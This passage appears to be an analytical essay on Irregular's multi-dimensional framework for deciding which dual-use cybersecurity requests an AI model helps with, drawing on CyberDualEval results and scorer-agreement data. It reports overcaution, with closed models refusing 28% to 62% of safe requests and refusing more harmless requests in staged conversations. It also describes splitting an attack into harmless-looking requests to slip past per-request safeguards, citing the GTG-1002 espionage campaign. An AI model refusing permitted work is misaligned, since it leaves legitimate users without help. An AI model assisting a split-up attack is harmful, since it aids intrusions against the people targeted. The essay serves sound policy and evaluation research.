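That policy is so strict that an assistant following it would refuse to review a company's internet address settings and suggest safer ones, because the experts rated the request medium-risk, even though they also rated its defensive benefit significant. The other two policies use all five ratings in a decision tree, and both allow the review. Only the more permissive of those two allows help with switching off a network's alerts for traffic to certain addresses. An organisation can adjust its policy by moving a cutoff, for example by accepting medium risk when the benefit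 is significant.

The next table applies the framework to three requests. The ratings are illustrative and don't come from Irregular, except for the frequency of scanning code, which the researchers rated "quite common" in a similar example. The looser policy is also made up for illustration. It allows a request at any level of risk if the benefit is significant and legitimate users make the request at least occasionally. Otherwise, it follows the strict policy.

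| | Explaining how ransomware spreads | Scanning one's own code for flaws | Writing a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive contribution | Almost none | Minimal | Primary execution |
| Offensive risk | Low | Low | High |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice | Practitioner | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Significant | Significant |
| Legitimate frequency | Quite common | Quite common | Occasional |
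| Strict policy | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Looser policy | Help | Help | Help |

The results depend on details that these short descriptions leave out. An explanation of ransomware that described one family's methods thoroughly enough for a reader to copy them would deserve a higher risk rating, and the strict policy would then refuse it. The words "one's own" don't affect the second request's ratings, so someone examining stolen source code would get the same help.

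In 2024, Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* suggested that a reasonable policy might refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for older ones that most systems should have fixed. A flaw's age isn't one of the five dimensions, so scorers would have to reflect it in the risk rating. The researchers also suggested different policies for different levels of verification, so a developer could use the strict policy for the public and the looser one for verified penetration testers.

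Anthropic also weighs attackers' gains against defenders' in its four classes for Fable 5, but it sorts requests by activity. PurpCode's rules, like Irregular's, concern content, but they ban anything that could enable an attack, regardless of its defensive value.

### Evidence that content ratings track danger

The researchers claim that their approach resolves inconsistencies in current models' behavior. The worked examples they offer as support show that the ratings can justify different decisions, but don't measure how much more consistent a model would become. The models they compared were following their own developers' training and rules, not the framework.

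The way the researchers built the framework also limits what the examples can prove. Security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, then looked for pairs that had identical ratings but that a reasonable policy might treat differently. They added or refined a dimension whenever they found such a pair, and stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples. The dimensions were therefore bound to separate those examples well. Irregular describes the result as a synthesis of expert judgement rather than an objective measurement.

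*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the general idea. The test is built on 430 real flaws and hacking-contest challenges. For each one, three security experts rated how far a proof of concept would take someone towards a working attack. Their scale runs from 1, for showing that a flaw exists, to 4, for something that achieves the attacker's aim with almost no changes. The scale measures much the same thing as Irregular's offensive contribution.

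The team then checked whether the ratings predicted real uplift. They asked two AI models to develop exploits, with and without a proof of concept to start from:

| Rating of the proof of concept | Model | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
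| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The models also needed much less text to finish when they had a proof of concept rated 3 or 4. The samples are small, and three extra successes out of 24 could easily be chance, but the pattern suggests that experts can judge an answer's usefulness to an attacker from its content. Young and Moody's prompt banks include no such check of their division between code and knowledge.

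Current models don't seem to make this distinction well. Saebo and colleagues counted ratings of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky. Five of the seven closed models they tested refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything.

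CyberDualEval treats every request for an exploit as one a model should refuse. Irregular's framework also counts defensive benefit, so it can allow some of these requests. A model following one of Irregular's looser policies could therefore score badly on CyberDualEval.

### Would two scorers give the same ratings?

Irregular's researchers acknowledge that experienced professionals may rate the same request differently. Their annotators disagreed about whether extracting data from a Windows password database requires the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. The researchers call ratings of expected frequency "highly subjective" because experts tend to rely on what they have seen in their own jobs. They recommend combining several people's ratings and estimating frequency from data instead of opinion.

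The CyberDualEval ratings give an idea of how large the problem could be. Pairs of experts chose exactly the same rating 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.615. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it can also penalise near misses less than large disagreements. Young and Moody's model judges agreed more closely, but they only had to distinguish programs from text.

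Scoring requests on several dimensions gives scorers more chances to disagree. Suppose two scorers agree 82.4% of the time on whether a request passes the cutoff for risk, and just as often for benefit. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on both only about 68% of the time. They would agree on the final decision somewhat more often, because a request that fails either test is refused, so they can disagree about one test and still both refuse.

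Security professionals have had similar trouble with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), even though it has detailed instructions. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and later asked 59 of them to rate the same vulnerabilities again. Of those 59, 68% gave different severity ratings.

Averaging more scores reduces random variation but can't settle what a rating should cover. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers could exploit by an easy method or a hard one, with different effects. One organisation scored the method with the greatest impact, while others might combine the two, and both approaches are defensible. A request for a password-testing program raises the same problem, because the program could check one office router or attack thousands of accounts. Irregular's scorers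 would need to know whether to rate the worst plausible use or the most typical use.

An assistant also can't wait for a panel of experts before answering. Irregular's researchers say that practical use would require an automatic classifier, perhaps trained on requests that experts have rated, but they don't build one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) automates part of the job by having a language model judge the capability in a marked passage and estimate the probability that the passage involves prohibited help. Calling the work an exercise doesn't automatically excuse it. But the classifier gives one probability under a fixed policy, so an organisation that wanted to weigh risk against benefit itself would need separate ratings.

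### Harmless requests that add up to an attack

The framework rates each request by itself, so someone could divide an attack into parts that each contribute very little. Irregular's researchers cite GTG-1002, an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example of how safeguards on individual requests can fail. They say the requests in such cases may look harmless alone but together provide decisive parts of an attack.

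They consider rating single requests necessary but not sufficient. They would add systems that look at a user's history or combine evidence from several requests, but leave the design to future work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes test conversations for this problem, in which an assistant completes small subtasks until their pattern reveals a harmful purpose.

Models can become more cautious when a task develops in stages within a conversation. Yang and colleagues compared direct requests with conversations that moved from an explanation to a limited demonstration and then asked for another version. Full compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, and some of the new refusals mentioned earlier parts of the conversation. But compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180, so danger alone doesn't explain the added caution. Because each conversation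 also contained the original request in full, the experiment gives little evidence about attackers who never reveal the whole task or who spread it over several accounts.

### When the user admits to a bad purpose

Irregular's case against relying on intent is convincing for claims of good intent, because such a claim alone shouldn't be enough to get a model to write an exploit. Ignoring these claims would also protect honest users, since *Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests that mentioning permission made models refuse students more often.

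An admission of bad intent is different, because few people with good reasons would invent one. Both OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution would have the model turn away someone who says they want to learn how keyloggers work so they can read an ex-partner's messages. A policy based only on content would probably allow the request, because a general explanation contributes almost nothing to an attack and carries little risk. The argument that attackers hide their intentions doesn't apply here, since this person has stated theirs.

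Refusing a user who states a plan to hurt someone may not prevent much harm, because the user can ask again without giving a reason. But honest users lose almost nothing, and the model avoids knowingly helping with the plan. A developer could combine the two approaches: technical content would set the maximum help available, and stated malice would reduce it. A stated good purpose wouldn't raise the maximum unless the developer had verified it. The model would still have to distinguish a real threat from a line in a novel.

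Jones and colleagues propose a different combination for agents that test websites. The agent would first examine the target to find out what it really is, then consider that evidence together with the user's stated intent. It would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide all other cases by context.

This takes the target into account, which a content rating can fail to do, since the same exploit code might run against a practice server or a hospital. But under this proposal, even a tester the hospital had hired would get no help. Most security work also falls into the context-dependent group, whose boundaries Jones and colleagues say others still need to work out. And a chat assistant often has no target to inspect.

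### Who chooses the cutoffs

Irregular's researchers don't recommend any of their three example policies. They leave the choice to each organisation because, according to the company's 2024 article, organisations differ in their needs, resources and tolerance for risk. This is sensible for a bank choosing what its own staff may do with an AI model, but less satisfactory for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, because the people who would suffer from an attack have no say in how much risk the developer accepts. Two developers could also give a request identical ratings and still make opposite decisions, so the framework wouldn't make different assistants consistent.

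Commercial interests could influence the cutoffs too. Refusing a common request annoys many customers, and a policy that weighs expected frequency formally takes that into account. Suppose that each month 10,000 legitimate users and 1,000 attackers make one request, while 100 legitimate users and no attackers make another. A policy based on legitimate frequency would favour the first request, although the second is safer. The researchers recognise this problem and suggest that the ratio of attackers to defenders might be a better measure, but it would be hard to estimate because attackers rarely identify themselves.

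Irregular isn't a neutral party either. Although the UK AI Security Institute partly funded the research, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. That experience is useful for designing a framework, but it is also a reason for regulators or independent security experts to help choose the cutoffs.

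Developers could at least publish their ratings and policies so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Irregular's researchers do this for some of their examples. They list each request's ratings beside the decision under each policy, so a reader who disagrees with a refusal can check the ratings that led to it.
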